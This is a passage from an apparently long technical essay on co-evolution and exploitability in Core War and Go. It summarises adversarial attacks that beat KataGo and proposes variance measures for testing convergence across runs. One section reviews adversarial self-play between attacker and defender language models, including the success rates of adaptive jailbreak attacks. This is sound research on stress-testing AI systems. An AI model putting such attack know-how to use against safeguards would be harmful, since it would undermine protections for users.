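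Another control, specific to repeated rounds, would be to replay the opponents from a finished run. In Core War, a new search could face another run's champions in their original order, with the same number of iterations per round. It would start each round from its own earlier champions, because copying the other run's programs into its grid would give it a head start. The opponents would change and grow stronger as in ordinary co-evolution, but they wouldn't respond to the new search. If the new search produced equally general warriors, a varied sequence of opponents would be enough to produce that generality. If it did worse, opponents' responses to a search's particular weaknesses would matter too.

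## Strong players that a dedicated opponent can still beat

Spiral Bomber, the strong evolved warrior from Core War, beats about 80% of the human-written test warriors but loses to 49 of them. That is a good record against randomly chosen opponents, but an attacker who can choose the opponent needs only one of those 49. A high average against unseen opponents is therefore weak evidence of security. Even a worst-case score covers only the opponents in the test, and an attacker can build a new warrior.

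Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the test set contains equal numbers of the three moves. A player who always throws rock averages 0, and so does one who picks each move at random. But an opponent who always throws paper beats the rock player every time and averages 0 against the random one.

Exploitability measures this difference:

```
exploitability of s = (best average result any opponent can get against s)
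                      − (value of the game)
```

A game's value is the average result that perfect play guarantees. It is 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 1 in a Core War duel. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and throwing at random has an exploitability of 0.

Nobody can check every opponent in a large game, so researchers estimate how exploitable a strategy is by training an opponent to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives only a lower bound. A successful attack proves that the strategy has a weakness, but an attack may fail just because the attacker needed more training.

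### How the test works

A full test goes like this:

1. Freeze the strategy, so that it stops learning.
2. Train a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving, and record the opponent's win rate.
3. Retrain the strategy until it beats that opponent.
4. Freeze it again and train another new opponent.

Anyone who stops after step 3 knows only that the strategy can now beat one particular attacker.

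Freezing a player's strategy makes it much easier to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tested a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that an opponent that never changes is a fixed part of the environment, so a small network can learn to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the attacker's success rate after step 2 as its estimate of exploitability. A policy trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player games, so practice against opponents seems to help.

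Testing a player against a dedicated opponent needs more care when both players can gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary attacker cut its partner's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins, which reveals nothing about the partner's skill. A method designed to avoid such sabotage found a real weakness: the partner relied on the two players always passing each other clockwise. Its reward was 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the attacker. This problem doesn't arise in Go and Core War, because sabotaging the opponent there is the same as winning.

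### How a poor Go player beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach an unexploitable strategy, but Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, note that practical versions have no formal guarantee of settling on a strategy. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead from the current position, and its users measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

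Wang and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It started from random play, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

Their first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day). The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

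So the researchers trained another attacker against the patched KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well above the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo.

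The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but most amateurs beat the attacker. Such cycles therefore exist even among very strong Go programs, although some researchers had expected them to fade as skill rises. Without any training against them, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Separate projects that relied on self-play had apparently produced the same weakness.

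People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start in the match he won 2–1 against KataGo in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The matches used different versions and conditions, but they suggest that knowing one weakness can help a player far more than being good at Go.

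### Repairing one attack at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost nothing against the new versions. But further training made it dangerous again, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept finding attacks as KataGo's training continued:

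| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 1,865 |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 |

The GPU-days for each attacker include any training it inherited from an earlier attacker. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

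Each repair worked well against the attacks it targeted. After the developers added positions from both December 2023 attacks, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. But when Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of games against the repaired version.

They also tried a systematic arms race that began with the 2022 version. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then froze KataGo and retrained the attacker. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo typically beat every attacker from earlier rounds. This would look like nearly perfect progress on the triangular chart from tests against ancestors.

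The final version of KataGo never trained against the attacker produced in round nine. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early attacker that didn't yet use the ring strategy, and the other from the original ring attacker.

| Attacker | GPU-days | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
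| From round nine | 7,337 | – | 59% |
| Outside, from the early attacker | 1,401 | 81% | 4% |
| Outside, from the ring attacker | 2,434 | 91% | 5% |

The attacker from round nine still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. So nine rounds of training didn't make KataGo secure, though they made KataGo much harder for the outside attackers to beat when it searched deeply. The training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games, although simplified training settings may explain some of this.

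All three attackers used rings. The rings differed in details such as the size and shape of the stones inside them, but a person who can defend against one attacker can almost certainly defend against the others. KataGo seems to have learned specific responses instead of the general idea. Its developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on LessWrong, explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play and vary enormously. An attacker probably finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and concentrates on those, leaving many others undiscovered. The nine rounds therefore included few kinds of attack, despite the large number of games.

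KataGo is now considerably stronger. According to its training log, the main run switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. The log lists no tests against freshly trained attackers. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, and such games are unlikely to reveal a weakness that all the networks share. Switching to transformers may not be enough to remove the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues trained their own transformer and a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

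### Language models as attacker and defender

Researchers have since applied the same idea to the safety of language models. One model learns to write prompts that draw out harmful answers, and another learns to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. As in the arms race in Go, the defender faces new attacks as it improves.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared this joint training with training only the defender against unchanging attacks. In training, the defender that faced unchanging attacks quickly reached nearly perfect safety scores and refused harmful requests more reliably than the jointly trained one. But on outside benchmarks, the jointly trained defender was substantially more robust. This is good evidence that changing attacks can make a defence more general, but it doesn't measure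 how exploitable the jointly trained defender is, because the benchmarks weren't designed to break that particular defender.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) comes closer to such a measure. After joint training, the researchers froze the defender and ran three established attack procedures that adapt to the model they target. On average, the attacks succeeded about half the time against the original model, a third of the time against an earlier jointly trained model, and a seventh of the time against the new one. The new defender did worst against the one procedure that produces attacks unlike those its training focused on. The fall is large, but an attacker who can keep trying can still easily exploit a system that fails one time in seven. Stronger attackers, trained at length against the new defender alone, might do better than these three procedures.

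Longer contests can show whether old defences survive new attacks. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacker and defender programs adapted to each other over eight generations in simulations of a car and a humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and the defenders partly recovered, but some failures persisted to the end. For the humanoid, the researchers also ran each attack without a defence and excluded those that had no effect, so that the defender wasn't credited with stopping harmless attacks. Each platform had only one run, so the experiment can't show how often defenders recover.

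Security researchers have two general reasons to doubt that retraining will solve this problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that someone attacking an AI agent can study the finished defence and then adapt, so the attacker always moves last. *Position* (2025) points out that defences for machine-learning models in general have to protect every route, because an attacker needs only one that is open.

### Whether each round makes the next attack harder

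An imperfect defence can still be useful if every round makes a successful attack take more resources, because attacks may eventually require more than anyone is willing to use. Wang and colleagues thought this plausible for KataGo, since retraining their attacker after the first repair took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had.

To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues define what they call training-compute robustness:

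```
robustness of s = least computation needed to train an opponent
                  that beats s in at least a chosen share of games
```

The opponent is allowed no more computation per move than s uses. Researchers can measure only an upper bound on the resources an attack needs, because there may be an undiscovered attack that needs fewer.

Against KataGo after nine rounds, the outside attacker that started from the early attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, which is less compute than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it had stalled at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days. Repeated rounds seem to have increased the compute needed to beat KataGo when it searches deeply, but not when it searches little. The result at 4,096 visits is uncertain, though, because the original attacker also made little progress for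 several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

The amount of training in each round of the arms race can't settle the question. The attackers used 238 GPU-days in round one, 1,195 in round four and 308 in round eight, but the researchers stopped them at different win rates, sometimes because training had become too slow. Expressing an attacker's training as a percentage of KataGo's is also misleading, because further KataGo training lowers the percentage even if it does nothing for security. The outside attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the total for the final KataGo and would be 6.5% of the total for the original.

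A better measurement would train several new attackers against frozen versions of the defender from several rounds, say 0, 3, 6 and 9. All the attackers would start from the same point, which couldn't be an attacker from the arms race. A plot would then show, for each round, how many GPU-days they need to win half their games at a fixed number of visits. A rising line would mean that repeated training is making the defender harder to beat, while a plateau would mean that each round is mostly replacing one weakness with another. The comparison should also include the compute needed for the defense, most of which goes to finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the repairs only 282.

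The same measurement would take far less computation in Core War. Researchers could run new searches against champions from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20, much as Kumar and colleagues did against single human-written warriors. Each search would start from the same simple programs, and researchers would count the iterations until it produced a program that beats the champion. The existing runs with K = 1 can't replace this test because their grids already hold the earlier champions, so the attackers' starting point changes along with the target.

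## Measuring how far behaviour spreads across runs and rounds

Convergence, unlike generality, is a property of a set of champions rather than a single one. To test the convergence claim, researchers have to measure how much champions from separate runs differ in behaviour and whether those differences shrink over successive rounds.

### Three kinds of spread

Three quantities can all go by the name of diversity:

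- **Spread within a population** is how much the strategies in one run differ at one moment. In Digital Red Queen, the population is the grid of programs that the search has kept. This spread shows whether the search still has varied material to work with.
- **Between-run variance** is how much the champions of independent runs differ at the same round. It shows whether runs that began with different programs are approaching the same behaviour.
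- **Within-run change** is how much a run's champion differs from the previous one. It shows whether that run is settling down.

The Core War finding concerns between-run variance and within-run change, and either can fall without the other. Suppose 96 runs of rock-paper-scissors all start with rock, and each new champion has to beat only the last one. All the runs then cycle through paper, scissors and rock at the same time, so between-run variance is always zero, but no run ever settles on one move. If a third of the runs always played rock, a third paper and a third scissors, within-run change would be zero and between-run variance would stay high. Neither quantity depends much on the spread within a population, since all the runs could keep the same wide assortment of programs and pick the same champion from it.

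Much of the research on diversity in games concerns populations. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) defines a population's "effective diversity" as

```
d = sum over all pairs (i, j) of
      p_i × p_j × (what i wins from j, or 0 if i doesn't win)
```

where the p's are Nash equilibrium weights. For rock, paper and scissors, each weight is 1/3 and three of the nine ordered pairs are wins, so d is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If one strategy beats all the others, it gets all the weight and d is 0, however varied the rest are. *Pick Your Battles* (2021) gives the reason for taking strength into account: there are far more ways to play badly than to play well, so a population of poor players can look very diverse. For the same reason, between-run variance is best read alongside generality.

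More variety isn't necessarily better either. In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and Yao co-evolved strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, using several techniques to keep the population varied. One technique gave more credit for beating opponents that few other strategies could beat. The techniques didn't reliably produce more general strategies. Variety did help when the population split into specialists and the right specialist could be matched to each opponent often enough.

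### From scores to a variance

Between-run variance takes five steps to measure:

1. Choose a set of test opponents and keep it the same for every run and round.
2. Play each champion against all of them and record its list of scores, which is its phenotype.
3. For one round and one opponent, compute the variance of the scores across runs.
4. Average these variances over all the opponents.
5. Repeat this for every round and plot the results.

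With R runs and N opponents, the variance in a given round is

```
V = (1/N) × sum over opponents j of
      (1/R) × sum over runs r of (x_rj - m_j)²
```

Here x_rj is the score of run r's champion against opponent j, and m_j is the average score against that opponent over all runs. Take three runs and four opponents, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 |
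|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Against opponent 1, the average is 2/3 and the variance is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 0.222. The other columns also have two equal results and one different one, so V is also 0.222. If all three champions later score (1, 1, 1, 0), V falls to 0.

When the scores are only wins and losses, V equals (R − 1)/(2R) times the share of opponents against which two champions get different results, averaged over all pairs of runs. Runs A and B differ on all four opponents, while A and C differ on two, as do B and C. The average share is two thirds, and multiplying by 1/3 gives 0.222 again. With 96 runs the multiplier is almost one half, so a variance of 0.10 would mean that two champions get different results against about 20% of the opponents on average.

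Core War scores still contain some luck after averaging over 20 battles, so 96 copies of the same program would have a variance above zero. A single battle's score lies between 0 and 2, so its variance can't exceed 1, and luck adds at most 1/20, or 0.05, to the variance of the averaged scores. Researchers can estimate the actual contribution by testing each champion in two separate sets of battles. They can then subtract half the average squared difference between each champion's two scores from V.

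The within-run change is the average squared difference between a champion's scores and its predecessor's, calculated from the same lists of scores. Going from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0) changes two scores out of four, so the change is 0.5. Comparing only neighbouring rounds can hide a gradual drift, because many small steps in one direction add up to a large change. Comparing champions five or ten rounds apart would reveal it. But a single longer gap can also mislead, since a run that cycles through rock, paper and scissors seems not to change if we look only at every third round.

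### Strength and pattern

Champions can differ because some are stronger than others or because they beat different opponents, and V splits exactly into these two parts. Let a_r be the average score of run r's champion over all opponents, and let a be the average of these over all runs. Then

```
x_rj - m_j = (a_r - a) + e_rj,
where e_rj = x_rj - a_r - m_j + a
```

The term e_rj is the part of a score that neither the champion's overall strength nor the opponent's overall difficulty explains. For any one run, the e's add up to zero over the opponents. When we square both sides and average, the products of the two terms therefore cancel, which leaves

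```
V = variance of a_r over the runs + average of e_rj²
```

The variance of a_r is the variance in strength, and the average of e_rj² is the variance in the pattern of results. In the example, all three champions average 0.5, so the strength part is 0 and all of the 0.222 comes from the pattern. If instead one champion scored 0.1 more than a second against every opponent, and a third scored 0.1 less than the second, V would be 0.007, all of it from strength.

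This split follows *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which divides a table of agents' scores on tasks into average skill, average difficulty and a remainder. Here, opponents take the place of tasks. In the paper's related example from Go, one version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo, which gives each player a single overall rating, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

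If the scores are only wins and losses, a difference in strength usually shows up partly as pattern. Suppose three champions score (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). V is 0.111, of which 0.042 is strength and 0.069 is pattern, although the champions seem to differ only in strength, since each beats every opponent that the weaker ones beat. The pattern part arises because the stronger champions' extra wins come against particular opponents. Graded scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a champion can't improve on the highest possible score against an opponent.

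V also depends on which opponents are in the test. If three champions score (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), then V is 0.056. Adding nine copies of opponent 4 raises V to 0.171, although no champion has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that redundant copies of a task or an agent shouldn't affect an evaluation. Using the same opponents in every round keeps the rounds comparable, but the trend in V can still depend on the mix of opponents. If the champions became more alike in their results against bombers and less alike in their results against scanners, whether V fell would depend on how many of each were in the test. Plotting a separate curve for each type of opponent would show both changes.

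### The Core War curves

Kumar and colleagues measured the variance between their 96 runs and the change within each run, using the same 317 test opponents they used to measure generality. The variance in the phenotype fell over the rounds, and the change within each run slowed. The variance of the code embeddings between runs stayed about the same.

Kumar and colleagues had partly expected the slowdown within runs, since each new champion matters less in a longer history, but the fall in variance between runs surprised them. A growing history can slow every run, but it doesn't obviously bring the runs closer together, because they could slow down while still far apart. Kumar and colleagues suggest that there is a "universal attractor", a kind of behaviour that runs approach wherever they start. However, they report only the total variance, without dividing it into strength and pattern. The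 total would also fall if weak champions caught up with strong ones while still beating different opponents, and it can fall for other reasons without any shared strategy.

As with generality, the researchers fitted straight lines or logarithmic curves. For a falling variance, the logarithmic form is

```
V in round r = a - b × ln(r)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that V fell by 15% between rounds 1 and 20. On this curve, V would halve after about 22,000 rounds and reach zero after about 470 million. In general, it reaches zero at round e^(a/b), which is why Kumar and colleagues say that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

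The logarithmic curve is unreliable that far out, because it eventually predicts a negative variance. Over about 20 rounds, it also looks much like a curve that levels off, say at 80% of the starting value. If the true curve levels off, the runs would stay different however long they continued.

The researchers also tested whether each slope was zero, and these p-values need the same caution as those for generality. A slope can't be fitted to each run separately, because the between-run variance in each round is calculated from all 96 runs together. A researcher could instead resample the runs 1,000 times, each time drawing 96 at random with repeats allowed and recomputing the whole curve and its slope. If nearly all the slopes were negative, the fall wouldn't depend on a few unusual runs. The runs for code, where the curve is flat, should be resampled too, because failing to detect a slope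 doesn't show that there is none. The range of resampled slopes would show how large a fall the test could have missed.

### A weak pressure, visible only over many runs

Kumar and colleagues describe the pressure to converge as weak and note that it doesn't appear in every run. A single run has no between-run variance, but we can track its distance from the average champion of all the runs. V is the average squared distance, so it can fall even if many runs move away from the average champion. For example, if all 96 runs start equally far from it, and the squared distance then falls by 30% for 60 runs and rises by 10% for the other 36, V falls by 15%.

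A fall of that size is hard to detect with few runs. For a single normally distributed score, the standard error of a variance estimated from n runs is about √(2/(n − 1)) times the variance, which is 15% with 96 runs and 47% with ten. Averaging over many opponents reduces the error, but not by much if scores against different opponents tend to rise and fall together. The fitted curve also combines many rounds, so with 96 runs it can show a trend that would be unclear from comparing any two rounds.

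A fall in variance is also different from runs changing in the same way. *Detecting (non)parallel evolution in multidimensional spaces* uses "parallel" in the geometric sense, for lineages that move in the same direction. If one run's champion goes from scores of (0.2, 0.6) against two opponents to (0.5, 0.9), and another's goes from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.5), both have improved by the same amounts, but they differ as much as before. Improvement like this would raise generality in every run and leave V unchanged. To detect it, researchers would measure the angle between the two runs' changes, not the distance between their champions.

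### Separating starting points from luck

Two Core War runs can differ because they started from different warriors or because the language model happened to produce different edits. Biologists separate these causes by letting several populations evolve from each ancestor. In *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021) did this with the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*, exposing three populations from each of several ancestors to rising doses of an antibiotic. They measured chance by the differences between populations with the same ancestor, history by the differences between populations with different ancestors, and selection by the average rise in resistance.

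| Share of the variation in resistance to ceftazidime | Day 3 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 61.7% | 31.4% |
| Selection | 30.7% | 47.8% |
| Chance | 7.6% | about 21% |

The ancestors still mattered by day 12, but much less. The shares are parts of a total that includes selection, so the rise in the share due to chance doesn't by itself mean that populations with the same ancestor moved apart.

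Digital Red Queen had one run per starting warrior at each history length, so its between-run variance combines the effect of the starting warrior with chance. The same number of runs could separate the two effects if, for example, it were split into four runs from each of 24 starting warriors. If differences due to the starting warrior faded while differences between runs from the same warrior remained, the runs would be losing the influence of their starting points without converging on a strategy. If both kinds of difference faded, that would be much better evidence for an attractor.

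*Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* reports an experiment on fruit-fly populations that at first differed strongly in early fecundity. Their variance was at least eight times what sampling alone had produced in earlier studies. After 14 generations in the laboratory, the populations had converged. They had changed along different paths and at different rates, which a comparison of only the final populations would have missed.

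### Whether the code stayed different

The flat curve for code depends on the embedding, which can reflect names, comments and layout as well as instructions. Two programs with the same structure may therefore have quite different embeddings.

A count of distinct programs can also overstate how much they vary. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) shows this in an experiment without selection. A language model edited a small program for an agent in a grid world 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid edit, however the program performed. They counted the distinct programs in each chain of edits and the distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but replace its specific actions, directions and tests with placeholders. When they prompted the model for "a program with a small mutation applied", a chain contained an average of 52 different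 programs but only 1.7 skeletons. A traditional operator, which replaces random parts of a program with new random code, produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain.

The results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Of 150 chains with 50 prompt wordings, 87% contained fewer than 20 skeletons, but chains with one wording averaged 140. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons in a chain, while one chain by Claude Sonnet 4 contained a single skeleton. These numbers can't be applied to the Core War programs because the researchers didn't test GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote those programs, and used a very different language from Redcode.

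Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection in Digital Red Queen may have hidden structural convergence instead of preventing it. But their counts measure repetition within one lineage, so they don't show whether different lineages converged. Each of the 96 lineages could keep returning to its own template, and the variance between them would stay high. Comparing the skeletons of the 96 champions in each round would test the suggestion more directly. A Redcode skeleton might keep a program's operations and drop its numbers, names and comments, but it would not distinguish Dwarf from the version that adds 3 and eventually bombs itself.

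### Other ways to describe behaviour

A program's scores show what it achieves but not how it plays. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) treats differences in results and differences in behaviour as two kinds of diversity, and points out that researchers have no consistent definition of the term. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) describes a score-based measure that rewards a new strategy if its scores aren't a weighted average of those already in the population. A program that ties with everyone scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is midway between the scores of runs A and B. By this measure it adds nothing to that pair, even though it may play quite differently from both.

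The two axes of the search grid, processes started and memory touched, are the easiest alternative in Core War because the simulator already records them. Their spread between runs would show whether champions were converging on broadly similar tactics. But a bomber that drops DATs and one that drops SPLs in the same places could match on both axes and still affect a replicator very differently. Memory use also depends on the opponent, since a warrior that dies early touches few cells.

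An action trace, the sequence of things a program does, gives much more detail. Roboticists record a robot's sensor readings and motor commands and compare the records. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) describes several methods, of which the simplest is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. For a warrior, the trace could be the operations it executes. Dwarf repeats ADD, MOV, JMP. If we put one instruction that does nothing in front of it, the new version plays almost identically, but it is always one step behind, so the two traces differ at every position:

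```
Dwarf:            ADD  MOV  JMP  ADD  MOV  JMP
Delayed version:  NOP  ADD  MOV  JMP  ADD  MOV
```

Counting how often each operation occurs would avoid this problem but miss differences in order. Another method measures how much space is saved by compressing the two traces together rather than separately. It can recognise a delayed copy but needs much more computation. All these methods use only the sensor and motor records, which *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) identifies as their main weakness. A difference in those records may have no effect on the task. In Core War, moving every bomb one cell to the right could change a full trace completely without changing the results much.

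Neural-network players allow a more controlled comparison because two of them can face exactly the same situation. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) introduces expected action variation, which measures how much players' choices differ in sampled situations. The researchers use it to compare populations, not to test whether a population has any diversity, since trivial differences can make the value positive. The method doesn't suit warriors well because a warrior's code is part of the situation it faces.

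In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein and Yin (2025) studied programs that solve optimisation problems, recording how each one searched and measuring features of its code. The better programs concentrated more on promising solutions and stagnated less, which final scores alone wouldn't have shown. A similar study of the Core War champions could check whether those with similar scores also fight in similar ways.

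Rankings discard information in a different way, by ignoring differences in overall strength. Anne and colleagues grouped players in their tournament by how the opponents ranked against them. This method would treat a champion with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 the same as one with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because the three opponents rank in the same order against both. But tiny differences between nearly equal scores can change a ranking completely, so luck in the battles could make two identical warriors look different. If champions came to beat almost everyone by the same margin, their scores would be very similar but their rankings would be mostly noise.

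## Why variance can fall without a shared generalist strategy

Kumar and colleagues infer a "universal attractor" mainly from the fall in between-run variance. At least four other processes could lower that variance, and each needs its own control. Some of these controls need only the battle results the researchers already have.

### The ceiling on win rates

A champion that beats nearly everyone has few losses left by which it can differ from other champions. In the earlier example, three champions each beat two of four opponents, and V was 0.222. Now let each of them beat three:

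| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three champions beat opponent 1, so that column has no variance. The other columns each have two wins and a loss, which gives a variance of 0.222, and the average over all four columns is 0.167. V has fallen by a quarter, but each champion still has a different weakness. A loses only to opponent 4, B only to opponent 3 and C only to opponent 2.

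The higher win rate accounts for the whole fall in variance. When every result is 1 or 0, squaring the results doesn't change them, so their average square equals the win rate, p. The variance of all the results in the table is therefore p − p². This is 0.25 at a win rate of 0.50 and 0.1875 at 0.75, a ratio of 0.75. The fall from 0.222 to 0.167 has the same ratio.

To correct for this, researchers can compare V with the total variance of the scores in the same round, which has two parts:

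```
total variance = V + variance of m_j over the opponents
```

V divided by the total is 0.889 in both versions of the example, so the runs disagree equally in both, relative to what their win rates allow. If all three champions had beaten opponents 1, 2 and 3 and lost to opponent 4, the win rate would also be 0.75, but V and the ratio would both be 0. The ratio also works for graded scores.

In Core War, a simple ceiling effect probably does not explain the fall in variance. The product p(1 − p) is largest at a win rate of 50%, so improvement from a low starting point should raise the variance. The single-round specialists beat or tied about 28% of human warriors. A rise from 28% to 50% would increase p(1 − p) from 0.202 to 0.25, and the win rate would have to pass 72% before the product fell below its starting value. Spiral Bomber, which the researchers chose as a strong example, beats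 80% of human warriors, so the average champion may well have stayed below 72%.

Ties are a more serious concern. Kumar and colleagues calculated the variance from scores between 0 and 2, and a tie is worth 1, in the middle of that range. Suppose half the runs' champions score 1.8 against some opponent and the other half score 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.64. If half the champions in each group are later replaced by ones that survive to the end without killing anything, the replacements score 1 and the variance drops to 0.32. These survivors needn't play alike. Imp and a replicator that never attacks use very different tactics, but both would score about 1 against any opponent that can't kill them.

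Sturdier champions could therefore produce both of the main Core War results, because generality counts ties as successes. The search did favour warriors that are hard to kill. Sturdiness would be a shared trait, but a much less interesting one than a shared way of winning. Counting how often each champion kills each opponent, and separately how often it dies, would distinguish the two. If champions from different runs became similar in how often they die but not in which opponents they kill, the runs converged only on the ability to survive.

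### A larger pool averages out differences

A growing history makes the objective change less each round, so every run changes more slowly, as Kumar and colleagues expected. Slower change alone can't make separate runs more alike, but a growing history has another effect that can.

Suppose the best reply to a pool of opponents depends on the pool's average for one trait, such as how quickly the opponents spread through the core. If the trait has variance s² across opponents, and the opponents are independent, the average over n opponents has variance s²/n. The variance of the best replies across runs with ten opponents would then be a tenth of the variance across runs with one. Champions in a real run descend from one another, so they aren't independent and the variance would fall less.

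We could call the reply to an average opponent a generalist strategy. But if this reply is why variance falls, the fall depends on the number of opponents and doesn't require many rounds of co-evolution. Runs that faced ten varied opponents in their first round should then be about as similar as ordinary runs are after ten rounds.

Two checks require only the existing runs. With K = 1, the pool always contains exactly one opponent. If the variance fell as much at K = 1 as at K = 10, averaging can't be the main cause. With K = 10, the pool stops growing after round 10, so any further fall between rounds 11 and 20 needs a different explanation, although a delayed response to the earlier growth could account for some of it.

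### Opponents that grow alike

The 96 runs began against a diverse set of human-written warriors. Every opponent added later came from a search in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote the edits, using the same prompt throughout. With the full history, a run's human warrior makes up half the opponents in round 2 and a tenth in round 10. With K = 1, it's gone by round 2. The training conditions therefore started about as different as the researchers could make them, but by the end most or all of each run's opponents came from the same model and prompt.

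Champions that adapt to similar opponents may become similar themselves, whether or not they have found a good general strategy. The battle records can't show whether this happened, because each round's champions are the next round's opponents, and if both grow more alike, either could be the cause.

Choosing diverse starting warriors also raises the initial variance. If the method tends to produce a certain amount of variety whatever it starts from, the variance across runs with unusually diverse starting points will fall towards that level. An easy test would be to start a set of runs from 96 similar warriors, such as simple bombers. If their variance rose until it met the falling curve, the runs would be approaching a typical amount of spread rather than a common behaviour.

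But shared conditions don't always make populations alike. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They started ten populations from one ancestor and gave them all the same rewards. Every population improved, but the differences in fitness between them kept growing. Some divergence was inevitable because the populations began identical, but they hadn't converged again after tens of thousands of generations in the same environment.

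A direct test would swap the opponent pools of two Core War runs at round 10, while each run kept its own grid of programs. If run A's champions then began to score like run B's earlier champions, the opponents would be shaping the behaviour. If their scores stayed close to those of A's earlier champions, the programs already in the grid would matter more. The researchers would need to repeat this with many pairs and restart some runs with their own pools as controls.

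### The model's own habits

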